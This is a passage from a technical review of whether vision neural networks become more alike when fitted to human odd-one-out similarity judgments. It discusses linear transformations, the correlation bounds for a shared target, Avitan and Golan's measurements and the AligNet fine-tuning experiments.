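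But a property may be spread over several units. If we rotate network A's features by 45 degrees, each unit carries a mixture of animacy and color. The RDM stays the same, but a diagonal W can no longer raise animacy relative to color, so the correlation with the person stays negative whatever the weights. A full W can undo the rotation and then raise animacy. Rotating the features changes neither the RDM nor how well a full W can fit.

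A rectangular W has fewer columns than rows, so it mixes the features into a small number of new ones. The table shows how well each kind predicts the human choices, as an average over the twenty networks in Avitan and Golan's set:

| W | Entries to fit for 1,024 features | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 43.2% |
| Diagonal | 1,024 | 49.4% |
| Rectangular, 30 columns | 30,720 | 55.7% |
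| Full | 1,048,576 | 55.5% |

Reweighting features helps, and mixing them adds about as much again. In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) found the same order with judgments of bird pictures. Rescaling the features worked better than using the raw embeddings, and a general linear transformation worked better still. The fit improved further when the similarity of A to B could differ from that of B to A, which S = XWWᵀXᵀ does not allow.

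With 30 columns, the rectangular matrix was slightly more accurate than the full one for 16 of the 20 networks, although Avitan and Golan write that accuracy rose consistently from diagonal to rectangular to full matrices. Their description may be true of the 10-column matrix in their main comparison. Thirty well-chosen directions appear to be enough for nearly everything a linear fit can predict about these choices. If the fit also gives most of the variance to a few dozen directions that matter to people, networks that share those directions will look alike.

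### More features than images

With enough features, a network can match any geometry at all on a fixed set of images. Nine of Avitan and Golan's twenty networks have between 1,920 and 4,096 features, and there are only 1,854 THINGS images. Suppose that the embeddings of these images are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then the condition of Gideoni and colleagues holds automatically, because the only weighted sum that equals zero is the one with all weights zero. The matrix is easy to write down. If Y is a table of any target embeddings for the same images, then

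W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y gives XW = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y = Y

This works whatever the features represent. If each image had 2,048 random numbers as its features, an unpenalized W could reproduce the human geometry, or any other, exactly. Two such sets of random numbers, both fitted to the human geometry, would therefore end up with the same geometry. The eleven networks with fewer than 2,048 features could also fit the human geometry exactly for as many images as they have features.

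*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves a closely related result about similarity measures. If a measure is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation and there are at least as many features as images, it gives the same score to every representation whose embeddings are linearly independent. It therefore can't be used to distinguish a trained network from random numbers.

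The penalty discourages such exact matches. Most of the variation in a network's embeddings lies along relatively few directions. The nine networks with more features than images, for example, have effective dimensionalities between about 130 and 260. To match an arbitrary geometry, W would also have to use the other directions and stretch them enormously. If the images vary along some direction by only a hundredth of what the target geometry requires, W has to stretch that direction by a factor of about 100, which adds roughly 10,000 to R(W). Whether that is enough to prevent an exact match depends on λ.

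Researchers choose λ by testing the fit on new images. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues divide the objects into two groups, train on triplets from the first and test on triplets from the second. They discard every triplet that mixes the groups. With two-thirds of the objects used for training, this left about 433,000 of the 1.46 million triplets for training and 54,000 for testing.

Holding out triplets but not images would be easier, but it would be a much weaker test. Every image would appear in training, and a flexible W could learn where to place each one individually, much as VICE does. W can't do this for new images, so the fit to random numbers would get only a third of the new triplets right. Avitan and Golan's networks get between 51% and 60% with a full W, which means their features must contain information about what people find similar.

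However, good predictions for new images don't guarantee that the RDMs become as similar on those images as on the ones used for fitting. Avitan and Golan used separate groups of images to choose λ, but they fitted W to the human judgments and compared the RDMs on the same 1,854 images, so some of the similarity they measured could be specific to these images. The surplus of features is probably not the main explanation for the similarity, though. When they repeated their simulations with 500 features per network, too few for an exact match, the fitted networks were no easier to tell apart.

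### What a shared target implies

Two networks that move toward the same target will usually move toward each other, even without surplus features. We can calculate how far they must do so by treating a correlation as the cosine of an angle. If we subtract the mean from each RDM, whiten it and scale it to length 1, the whitened correlation of two RDMs is their inner product.

Let t be the target and let networks a and b each have a correlation of r with it. Each network then consists of a part along t and a residual at right angles to t:

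a = rt + √(1 − r²) e₁

b = rt + √(1 − r²) e₂

The residuals e₁ and e₂ also have length 1. Multiplying the two lines out gives

correlation of a and b = r² + (1 − r²) × (correlation of e₁ and e₂)

The last factor is at least −1, so the correlation between the networks is at least 2r² − 1. If the residuals are unrelated, the correlation is r². The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* derives both results for correlations in general and shows that r² is also the average when the residuals point in random directions.

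| Correlation of each network with the target | Lowest possible correlation with each other | If the residuals are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The lower bound comes from the triangle inequality for angles. If two networks are each 37 degrees from the target, they can be at most 74 degrees from each other. The inequality also holds for linear CKA, because the angle whose cosine is CKA is a proper distance, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) shows.

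Fitting the networks to a non-human target could also make them more alike. If a fit brought all twenty networks to a correlation of 0.8 with the geometry of an arbitrary other network, their correlations with one another would typically be about 0.64, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the unmodified networks. Any successful fit to a common target should produce some convergence, so convergence alone is not evidence that the networks had a human-like organization all along.

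Convergence beyond r² means that the networks share something the target doesn't explain. For example, if two networks each have a correlation of 0.8 with the target and also 0.8 with each other, their residuals have a correlation of (0.8 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.44. This similarity could have been there before the fit, but it could also arise because the target, VICE, is only an estimate of the human geometry. Networks fitted to the same 4.5 million judgments may agree on real human structure that VICE misses, or pick up the same chance patterns in the data.

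The networks also have to be able to fit the target. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues tested a deliberately wrong target by replacing the human choice in every triplet with a different image. Their fit, which included the term that preserves close neighbors, either left the representation unchanged or substantially worsened its performance on other tasks. It would be useful to compare the human fit with a fit to a nonhuman target that the same networks can predict equally well on new images. If the networks became just as alike after that fit, their convergence after the human fit would need no special explanation.

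## Measurements before and after a linear fit

Avitan and Golan made the most direct measurement of whether real networks converge in this way. They fitted a full W to each of twenty networks, using about 4.5 million human choices. They took each network's RDM before and after the fit, added VICE's RDM for reference, and calculated the whitened correlation between every pair.

That gives 820 correlations. Of these, 190 compare two unfitted networks and another 190 compare two fitted ones, so they show whether the networks converged. Twenty compare a network with itself before and after the fit, and forty compare a network with VICE. (The other 380 compare one network's original geometry with another network's fitted one.)

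### How similar the networks became

The correlations between unfitted networks were typically between 0.2 and 0.5. They were higher after the fit, but the size of the increase is unclear because Avitan and Golan give no average or range for the fitted networks. They show the values as colors in a grid, where the fitted networks form "a bright band of high off-diagonal similarity".

The missing number matters because two networks that each correlate r with a common target will correlate about r² with each other even if they share nothing else. Suppose the fitted networks correlate 0.6 with each other. If each correlated 0.8 with VICE, the expected value would be 0.64, so 0.6 would be unremarkable. If each correlated only 0.6 with VICE, the expected value would be 0.36, and the networks would have to share something that VICE doesn't explain. The correlations with VICE are also available only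 as colors. Avitan and Golan have released their code and data, so it should be possible to calculate both sets of numbers.

A map made with multidimensional scaling also summarizes the correlations. This method places points so that the distances between them match a table of dissimilarities as closely as possible. Each point represents a whole geometry rather than an image. A dot marks a network's original geometry, and an arrow leads from it to the fitted one. All the networks move toward VICE. The two that predict human choices best, a large vision transformer (ViT-L/16) and OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 architecture, start closer to VICE than the others. Three convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B7, NASNet-Large and Inception-ResNet-v2, start far away and move a long way.

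Movement toward VICE is expected, since VICE comes from an earlier release of the same human judgments. The map also shows distances only roughly. Drawing twenty equally different geometries correctly would take 19 dimensions, and the unfitted networks are not very far from equally different. A flat map therefore distorts many of the distances between them, so the correlations are better evidence.

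### How far each network moved

Avitan and Golan define the alignment-induced shift as one minus the whitened correlation between a network's original and fitted RDMs. A shift of 0 would mean that the fit left the relative distances between images unchanged. The table shows eight of the twenty networks, in order of their shift:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Shift | Effective dimensionality before | Effective dimensionality after |
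|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 59.6% | 0.17 | 47 | 16 |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 59.3% | 0.21 | 88 | 50 |
| CORnet-S | 43.1% | 55.3% | 0.26 | 73 | 24 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.9% | 53.5% | 0.45 | 103 | 48 |
| Meta AI SimCLR-L | 38.8% | 56.9% | 0.48 | 52 | 38 |
| DINOv2-L | 41.3% | 56.5% | 0.54 | 476 | 74 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 40.9% | 52.5% | 0.55 | 138 | 218 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 50.7% | 0.62 | 68 | 53 |

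The accuracies after the fit are for images left out of the fit, while the shifts and dimensionalities come from a final fit to the judgments of all the images.

The shifts are large, with a median of about 0.47 across all twenty networks, so a typical network's geometry after the fit correlates only about 0.53 with its original geometry. For six networks, this correlation is below 0.5, and the fit changed their geometry about as much as switching to a different unfitted network would.

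Networks that agreed better with people before the fit generally moved less. Across the twenty networks, the rank correlation between zero-shot accuracy and shift is about −0.76. That makes sense if all the networks move toward roughly the same place and some start nearer to it.

However, the size of a network's shift is a poor predictor of how much its accuracy improves. CLIP shifted the least and gained 12 percentage points. EfficientNet-B7 gained about the same with a shift three times as large, and ViT-L/16 gained only 6 points with a shift similar to CLIP's.

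Part of the reason may be that the choice rule uses inner products while the RDM uses distances. In the earlier example of the fox (2, 1), the starfish (2, 0) and the cat (0, 2), the cat is the odd one out. Adding 3 to the fur number of every embedding leaves all the distances the same. But the inner product of the fox and the cat becomes 20, against 16 for the fox and the starfish, so the starfish is now the odd one out. Real embeddings can have a large common offset like this. If the offset lies along a direction in which the images hardly vary, W can shrink that direction and change many choices with little effect on the RDM. So a small shift in the RDM doesn't always mean that the network already made human-like choices.

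The shift also doesn't distinguish movement toward the human geometry from any other change the fit makes. Only the correlations with VICE could separate the two.

### Fewer dimensions, but not the same number

The fit also changes the networks' effective dimensionality, which Avitan and Golan estimate as

ED = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

Here vᵢ is the variance of the embeddings along their i-th principal direction. If all the variances are equal, ED is the number of directions. If there are five directions with variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, ED is 8²/20 = 3.2. A fit that increases the largest variance to 16 lowers ED to 1.5, and a fit that reduces it to 1 raises ED to 5.

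Effective dimensionality fell in 19 of the 20 networks, and the median fell from roughly 140 to 60. DINOv2 had the largest drop, from 476 to 74. This fits the idea that W concentrates most of the variance in a few dozen directions that matter to people.

The exception is EfficientNet-B7, whose effective dimensionality rose from 138 to 218, although its geometry moved toward VICE like the others. As in the example, this can happen when a few high-variance directions help little in predicting people's choices. The fit shrinks those directions, so the others make up a larger share of the variance. Avitan and Golan don't examine which directions changed.

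The networks did not become more alike in their dimensionality. The highest value was ten times the lowest before the fit and more than thirteen times the lowest afterwards. Six networks still had values above 100, and all six have more features than there are THINGS images. The eleven networks with fewer features than images all ended up below 75. Perhaps the extra features let W adjust many minor directions to suit these particular images, but the networks with more features also tended to have higher values before the fit.

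A second measure, intrinsic dimensionality, gives a similar result. It uses the distances between near neighbors to estimate how many directions the images vary in locally. The estimate rose in eight networks and fell in twelve, averaging about 25 both before and after the fit. Its range widened slightly, from 16–33 to 14–38. The RDMs as a whole therefore became much more similar, but the networks kept their differences in how finely they spread out neighboring images. The whitened correlation could easily miss this because it mostly reflects broad divisions.

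### Earlier evidence from accuracy

Before anyone compared fitted geometries, researchers had evidence that a linear fit makes networks perform more alike. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues fitted more than seventy networks to the smaller THINGS release and found that the fit narrowed differences in accuracy among networks trained with different loss functions, among self-supervised networks, and among networks trained on images with text. For example, two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their classification loss scored 47.7% and 52.8% before the fit and 54.2% and 56.7% after it, so the gap between them fell by about half.

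The range of Avitan and Golan's accuracies also narrowed by about half, from 17 percentage points to 9.

The improvement also carried over to other images and a different task. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues applied the matrices they had learned from THINGS, without further fitting, to two sets of photographs from earlier studies, one of 118 images and the other of 144. For each set, 20 people had arranged the images on a screen, placing more similar ones closer together. The matrices substantially increased the correlation between the networks' similarities and the people's in both sets, which could not have happened if the fit worked only for the THINGS images.

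Networks that agreed better with people before the fit usually still did so afterward. The correlation between accuracy before and after the fit was 0.774 on THINGS, and the corresponding correlations for the two arrangement datasets were 0.749 and 0.519. Even after the fit, networks trained on image-text pairs, and one trained on about three billion labeled photographs, did better than networks trained on ImageNet. These stronger networks all scored between 60% and 61.5%, a little below VICE, even though the image-text training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images.

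The order was less stable in Avitan and Golan's smaller set of networks, where the rank correlation between accuracies before and after the fit was 0.59. SimCLR rose from 17th place to 5th, while ConvNeXt fell from 6th to 16th. A network's unmodified similarities are evidently not always a good guide to what a linear fit can extract from its features.

The results for the same type of network can also differ a lot between the two studies. Both columns below show accuracy on new images after a fit with a full matrix:

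| Network | Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues | Avitan and Golan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 59.6% |
| VGG-19 | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| SwAV ResNet-50 | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| Barlow Twins ResNet-50 | 50.5% | 55.6% |
| NASNet-Large | 55.8% | 51.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 55.8% | 50.7% |

The two studies match closely in the first three rows. In the last four, the two self-supervised networks (SwAV and Barlow Twins) rank below the two supervised ones in one study and well above them in the other. Avitan and Golan had about three times as many human choices, but more data can't easily explain why two networks got worse.

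For NASNet and Inception-ResNet, I'd look first at how the networks were trained.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used versions trained with an ordinary classification loss. In their tests, a ResNet-50 trained with that loss had a zero-shot accuracy of 50.9%, but one trained with label smoothing, which slightly softens all-or-nothing labels, reached only 45.8%. The self-supervised networks may differ because of the fitting procedure instead. The large shift of Inception-ResNet-v2 was measured on one trained copy of that network and may not hold for the architecture in general.

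### Why similar accuracy doesn't imply similar geometry

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still make very different choices. If each is right on 60% of the triplets, both must be right on at least 20%, but they could in principle disagree on all the others. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly warns that, in comparisons with the brain, average scores can mask differences between models that each account for a different part of the data.

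There are signs of such differences after the linear fit, though a single accuracy figure does not show them. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues sorted the triplets by the VICE dimension that best explained which two objects people paired. On triplets that depended on a sports-related dimension, image-text networks were still far ahead of most others after the fit. On a few dimensions, such as one for powdery things, they did worse than networks trained on ImageNet.

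The same study compared the networks' geometries using linear CKA, but only for unmodified embeddings. It found that pairs of networks with a higher CKA also agreed more often in their odd-one-out choices. The narrowing of accuracies after the fit is therefore only compatible with convergence, and the direct evidence for convergence comes from Avitan and Golan's RDMs.

### The same images, one layer and no control target

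Unlike the accuracy figures, the RDM comparison has the weakness of using the same images as the final fit. Each image appears in about 7,300 of the 4.5 million choices, so the fit has plenty of information about where W should place that image. VICE has the same advantage.

Fitted networks also move closer to people on the new photographs in the two arrangement datasets, so the convergence is unlikely to be only an artifact of reusing the images. However, this transfer does not measure how close the networks come to one another on new photographs. This could be tested directly by fitting each W on two-thirds of the images and comparing the networks' RDMs on the remaining 618.

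How well a network agrees with people before a fit also depends on the layer. Avitan and Golan compared only one layer of each network, which in a classifier is the one just before the class scores. For networks trained with an ordinary classification loss, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that the class scores agreed better with people before a fit. After the fit, the layer just before them was nearly always better. Starting from the class scores might therefore give smaller shifts for some classifiers, and perhaps a different amount of convergence.

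The comparison is also limited to one photograph per object type, so it includes the distance between a dog and a chair but not the distance between two dogs. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this leaves out much of what distinguishes networks. The study used twelve photographs of each THINGS object type, broke down the similarities in each of 162 networks into 50 dimensions, and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks.

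For the 10% of dimensions that reappeared most consistently across networks, about 78% of the variance was between object types. For the 10% most specific to one network, about 71% was between photographs of the same type. So networks could become very similar in how they arrange object types and still arrange individual photographs differently. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of linearly fitted networks using several photographs per type.

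The study by Mahner, Lam and colleagues helps explain why a linear fit would make networks more alike. They split each network's dimensions into a more shared half and a more specific half, and used each half alone to predict human odd-one-out choices. The shared half was right 42% of the time and the specific half 37%, where guessing gives 33%. But how widely a dimension was shared was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to its own network's similarities. Dimensions that other networks lack, and that help little in predicting human choices, therefore contribute a good deal to an unfitted network's similarities. A fit that favors useful dimensions should reduce that contribution and so make the networks look more alike. This is an inference, because the study did not apply linear fits, and the human-aligned networks it tested had their weights changed by further training.

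Avitan and Golan's geometry analysis also has no control in which networks are fitted to a nonhuman target, which would help show whether the human data played any special role. In their simulations, they do fit networks to choices generated by other networks, but they had first fitted the other networks to the human judgments, and they report no RDMs for the simulated fits.

A good control target could be simple. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 broad classes. The classes came from the representations of existing networks or from raw pixels, so the training used no human similarity judgments. The best of these networks still matched human similarities on THINGS more closely than any other network in the comparison, apparently because they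 grouped images into broad domains that also matter to people.

If broad groupings account for most of the match with people, they may also account for most of the convergence. One could test this by generating artificial odd-one-out choices from a handful of broad groupings and fitting the twenty networks to those choices. If the networks ended up much less similar to one another than after the human fit, the finer structure in the human choices would have to contribute to the convergence.

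## Experiments that retrain the networks on human-like judgments

A linear fit can only reweight and mix the features a network already computes. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights and therefore its features, so it might make networks more alike where a linear fit does not. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues fine-tuned seven networks with a method called AligNet. Their preprint dates from 2024, and *Nature* published the study in November 2025.

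Fine-tuning each network directly on the THINGS judgments is the simplest approach, but it works badly. The judgments cover only 1,854 images, and Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful networks immediately overfit to so few images and forget many of their earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested direct fine-tuning on two networks with many training settings. In almost every case, the network got worse at recognizing ImageNet categories from one example each. It also predicted the THINGS choices less well than the same network after AligNet, even though AligNet never trains these networks on the THINGS images.

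### From THINGS to ten million new triplets

AligNet works around the shortage of images by using a network's judgments in place of people's. This network is called the teacher, and the networks trained on its judgments are called students.

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, an image-text network similar to CLIP, whose embeddings have 1,152 numbers. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues froze it and fitted a full matrix W and an offset b to the THINGS data, with the same penalty that Avitan and Golan used to pull W toward γI. They fitted soft labels, which are the probabilities that VICE gives to all three possible choices, rather than the individual human choices. For a knife, a table and a candelabra, one person might choose the table, while VICE might give the table 45%, the candelabra 30% and the knife 25%. The soft label therefore also reflects how much people disagree. The fit raised the teacher's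 accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

The researchers then applied the fitted teacher to the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet and grouped the resulting embeddings into clusters with k-means. This method assigns each image to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its images, and repeats until little changes. They used the clusters to pick ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the softmax rule turned the teacher's similarities into three probabilities, without any new human judgments.

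Finally, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues fine-tuned each student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The loss for one triplet is

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where the p's are the teacher's three probabilities and the q's are the student's. If the teacher gives 70%, 20% and 10%, a student that gives 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of 0.03, and one that gives 10%, 20% and 70% has a loss of 1.17. A further term, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², penalizes the student's weights θ for moving away from their original values θ₀. It plays the same role as the penalty on W in the linear fit.

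The seven students are all vision transformers. Three of them, ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L (small, base and large), learned to classify ImageNet photographs from labels. DINOv1 and DINOv2 are self-supervised, CapPa learned to write captions, and the seventh is a smaller version of SigLIP. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used a single architecture because earlier work found that architecture hardly affects agreement with people. The experiment therefore tests whether networks with different training become more alike, but not whether convolutional networks and transformers do.

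### How similar the students became

According to Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, the students' representations are dissimilar before fine-tuning, especially in the networks trained on classification, and "become much more similar to each other" afterward. They show this in a figure, but the text of the preprint gives no values and doesn't name the measure of similarity. The methods section it cites for details describes only the category labels. Readers therefore can't tell from the text whether the students converged more than the twenty networks did after a linear fit.

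For each of four students, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues plotted the embeddings of about 85,000 ImageNet photographs along their two directions of greatest variance. The four maps look very different before fine-tuning. Afterward, all of them separate animals and food from objects such as furniture, clothing and musical instruments. The first 5 to 15 directions also account for a notably larger share of the variance than before, which resembles the drop in effective dimensionality after most linear fits. But two directions capture only a small part of the geometry, so students with similar maps could still differ in many ways.

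### Agreement with people under four conditions

Many more results are available on how well the students agree with people. The table shows those for the 118 photographs that Cichy and colleagues had people arrange on a screen. Each number is the rank correlation between a network's similarities and the people's, not between two networks. The "unfitted teacher" column is a control in which students went through the same procedure with a teacher that was never fitted to human data. In the linear-fit column, each network got its own W, fitted in the same way as the teacher's.

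| Network | Original | Unfitted teacher | Linear fit | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| ViT-B | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| ViT-L | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| CapPa | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| DINOv1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original networks range from almost no agreement with people to a moderate correlation. After AligNet, they all score practically the same.

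The linear fit worked well for four of the networks but left the three supervised transformers far behind. The same thing happened on THINGS itself, where these three reached only 44% to 50% after the fit and the other four reached 57% to 62%. The gap between the best and worst of the seven networks was 16 percentage points before the fit and 17 points after it. So a linear fit doesn't always make networks perform more alike, although it roughly halved the range of accuracies in Avitan and Golan's set.

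It isn't clear what limited these three networks. They may lack features that the human choices require, but a shortage of suitable photographs can't be the reason, because DINOv1 also learned from ImageNet and did much better. Supervised training doesn't always limit transformers this much either. Avitan and Golan's ViT-L/16, also a classifier, went from 53.7% accuracy before the fit to 59.3% after it, while the ViT-L here went from 34.8% to 44.4%. Details of the training or the fit must therefore matter a good deal. Fine-tuning did remove the limitation, since ViT-L reached 60.8% on THINGS after AligNet.

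Equal scores are still weak evidence that the students agree with one another. Rank correlations can be treated as angles, just like the correlations between RDMs, so two networks that each correlate at about 0.74 with people must have a correlation of at least 0.1 with each other. If they have nothing in common beyond their match to people, that correlation will be about 0.55. Only the direct comparison in the figure can show whether the students converged beyond that level.

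### The Levels dataset

THINGS triplets almost always show three quite different objects. To test finer distinctions as well, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a new set of human judgments called Levels, from 473 people who each judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs. The triplets are of three kinds:

- Coarse-grained triplets show things from three different categories.
- Fine-grained triplets show three things from the same category.
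- Class-boundary triplets show two things from one category and one from another.

ImageNet has many dog breeds and bird species, so drawing its classes at random would have produced a lot of triplets of dogs and birds. To avoid this, the researchers grouped the classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those. Five people judged each triplet. The class-boundary triplets were the easiest, with a median response time of 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for fine-grained and 3.3 for coarse-grained ones.

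A network's accuracy on Levels is the share of triplets on which it picks the same image as the majority of the five people. The human reliability scores are 61.9% for coarse-grained triplets, 65.9% for fine-grained ones and 89.2% for class boundaries. These scores measure how well individual people agree with one another, so a network that consistently predicts the majority can exceed them. After AligNet, all seven students exceeded the human scores on coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets, but none did on fine-grained ones.

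The largest gains were on coarse-grained triplets, where the average accuracy of the seven networks rose from 44% to 67%. ViT-L went from last place (35.5%) to first (68.6%). On fine-grained triplets, the average rose from 52% to 61%.

AligNet also made the students' uncertainty more like people's. A network is uncertain about a triplet when its three probabilities are nearly equal, and people tend to respond more slowly to triplets they disagree about. On coarse-grained triplets, the rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 before fine-tuning and from 0.33 to 0.38 afterward. The soft labels could help explain this, because the students learn from them which choices are close.

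### Shared categories or a shared teacher

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to the way people organize objects into categories. ImageNet's labels form a hierarchy, so any pair of photographs can be classified by how closely related their subjects are. Two golden retrievers share the narrowest category, a poodle and a golden retriever are both dogs, an owl and a poodle are both animals, and an owl and a truck share none of these categories.

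Relative to the average change, fine-tuning tended to move images of two dogs much closer together, images of two different kinds of animals somewhat closer, and images of an animal and a vehicle farther apart. The effect was stronger in networks whose original representations were less well organized. If every network regroups its images into the same categories, the networks' geometries will become more alike.

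This could happen because ordinary training puts few constraints on the broad arrangement. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues point out that a classifier has to separate its classes but can arrange them in any way. The training objective doesn't directly require tabby cats to be closer to other cats than to raccoons. Similarly, the self-supervised and image-text methods that pull matching embeddings together and push others apart barely constrain where a cluster lies once it is far enough from everything else. Different networks can therefore end up with different arrangements, and human judgments add the constraint that ordinary training lacks.

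But all the students also had the same teacher. Students trained to reproduce one network's answers should come to resemble that network, and hence one another, whether or not its answers are human-like. The students don't even need to start with representations of their own. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also trained a ViT-B that started from random weights. It did as well as students that had ordinary training first on two of four tests of recognizing broad categories from unfamiliar examples, and only slightly worse on the other two.

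The control with the unfitted teacher helps to separate the two explanations. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst of the seven networks, in percentage points:

| Test | Original | Unfitted teacher | Linear fit | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 16.4 | 3.5 | 17.1 | 3.1 |
| Levels, coarse-grained | 21.9 | 9.5 | 27.2 | 2.9 |
| Levels, fine-grained | 22.2 | 4.5 | 21.6 | 4.0 |
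| Levels, class boundary | 23.3 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

On THINGS and on fine-grained triplets, the unfitted teacher narrowed the gap almost as much as the fitted one. A common teacher therefore seems to be enough to make the students score alike on THINGS. Fitting the teacher to human judgments mainly raised their scores there. Students of the unfitted teacher averaged 48%, up from 42% originally, and students of the fitted teacher averaged 61%. The fitted teacher had a clearer advantage in narrowing the gap on coarse-grained triplets, which are most like THINGS.

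The control can't show whether the human data made the geometries converge, because Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues scored its students against people and on other tasks but report no comparison of these students with one another. On Cichy and colleagues' photographs, students of the unfitted teacher had correlations with people between 0.37 and 0.54, a wider range than AligNet's 0.74 to 0.75. But two geometries at the ends of that wider range could still have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. The students of the unfitted teacher might therefore be just as similar to one another as the AligNet students are, but share a less human-like arrangement.

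The students aren't simply copies of the teacher, either. The unfitted teacher's correlation with people on these photographs is 0.23, and all of its students scored higher. The choice of triplets may explain this. Two of the three images always come from the same cluster, so the training emphasizes broad groupings over the rest of the teacher's geometry. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues chose the triplets using ImageNet's labels instead of clusters, the students learned new categories from one example equally well, but they did substantially worse with completely random triplets. Some of the human-like structure may therefore come from the sampling, and that part would be present with either teacher.

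Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found better evidence that the human fit changes what the students learn. They compared two versions of ViT-B, one trained with the fitted teacher (the AligNet version) and one with the unfitted teacher. Within ImageNet categories, they found the 100 pairs of photographs that the AligNet version placed much closer together than the other version did, and the 100 pairs that it placed much farther apart. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and −0.12 with the other version's. Each of the 49 people gave higher ratings, on average, to the pairs that the AligNet version had placed closer together.

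These correlations apply only to pairs selected for extreme disagreement, and the instructions favored the kind of similarity that AligNet is supposed to capture. Even so, both versions started from the same network and ended up with different geometries, so the geometry that retrained networks come to share depends on the teacher. The result also shows that fitting networks to human judgments affects how they compare photographs of the same type of thing, even though THINGS has only one photograph per type.

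Comparing the students of the unfitted teacher with one another would show how much convergence a shared teacher produces by itself. Another useful test would give each student a different teacher, with all the teachers fitted to the same human judgments. If the students still converged about as much, copying a single network couldn't be the explanation.

### Differences that remain in the details

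Results on fine-grained triplets give some evidence that the students keep part of their original organization. DINOv1 was the most accurate network on these triplets both before and after fine-tuning, at 62.9% each time. DINOv2 stayed second and SigLIP third. Across the seven networks, the rank correlation between accuracy before and after AligNet was 0.79 on fine-grained triplets and −0.25 on coarse-grained ones.

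| Network | Coarse, before | Coarse, after | Fine, before | Fine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1% | 67.1% | 51.3% | 58.9% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 68.6% | 40.8% | 59.5% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 60.2% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 68.6% | 57.7% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% | 68.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |

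Seven networks are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The differences in accuracy are also small, at most four points after AligNet. They are probably not just sampling noise, because Levels contains nearly 30,000 triplets. But the accuracies don't show whether the students make the *same* choices on fine-grained triplets.

An older set of ratings by Peterson and colleagues shows a similar pattern. People rated the similarity of pairs of photographs from 0 to 10, with pairs drawn either from different categories or from a single one, such as animals or furniture. After AligNet, the students' correlations with these ratings were between 0.66 and 0.71 across categories and between 0.45 and 0.52 within them, where DINOv2 was clearly ahead. Most of the improvement within categories didn't require human data. The average within-category correlation was 0.35 for the original networks,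 0.44 after training with the unfitted teacher and 0.47 after AligNet.

The students would likely lose some of their individual differences in fine detail even without human judgments, because they also learn the teacher's own fine distinctions. The penalty on changes to the weights counteracts this. A stronger penalty would presumably preserve more of each student's original geometry but weaken its match with the teacher.

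### Preserving each network's local neighborhoods

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues had already addressed this trade-off in 2023 with a linear method that explicitly protects local structure. They call it gLocal, for global and local. It adds a new term to the usual linear fit. For each ImageNet photograph, a softmax turns the photograph's similarities to all the other photographs into probabilities, so that close neighbors get most of the total. The new term increases when these probabilities differ from those in the original network. The fit then minimizes

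(1 − α) × (loss on the human choices) + α × (change in the neighborhoods) + λR(W)

where R(W) is again the penalty toward γI. A larger α preserves more of the original neighborhoods.

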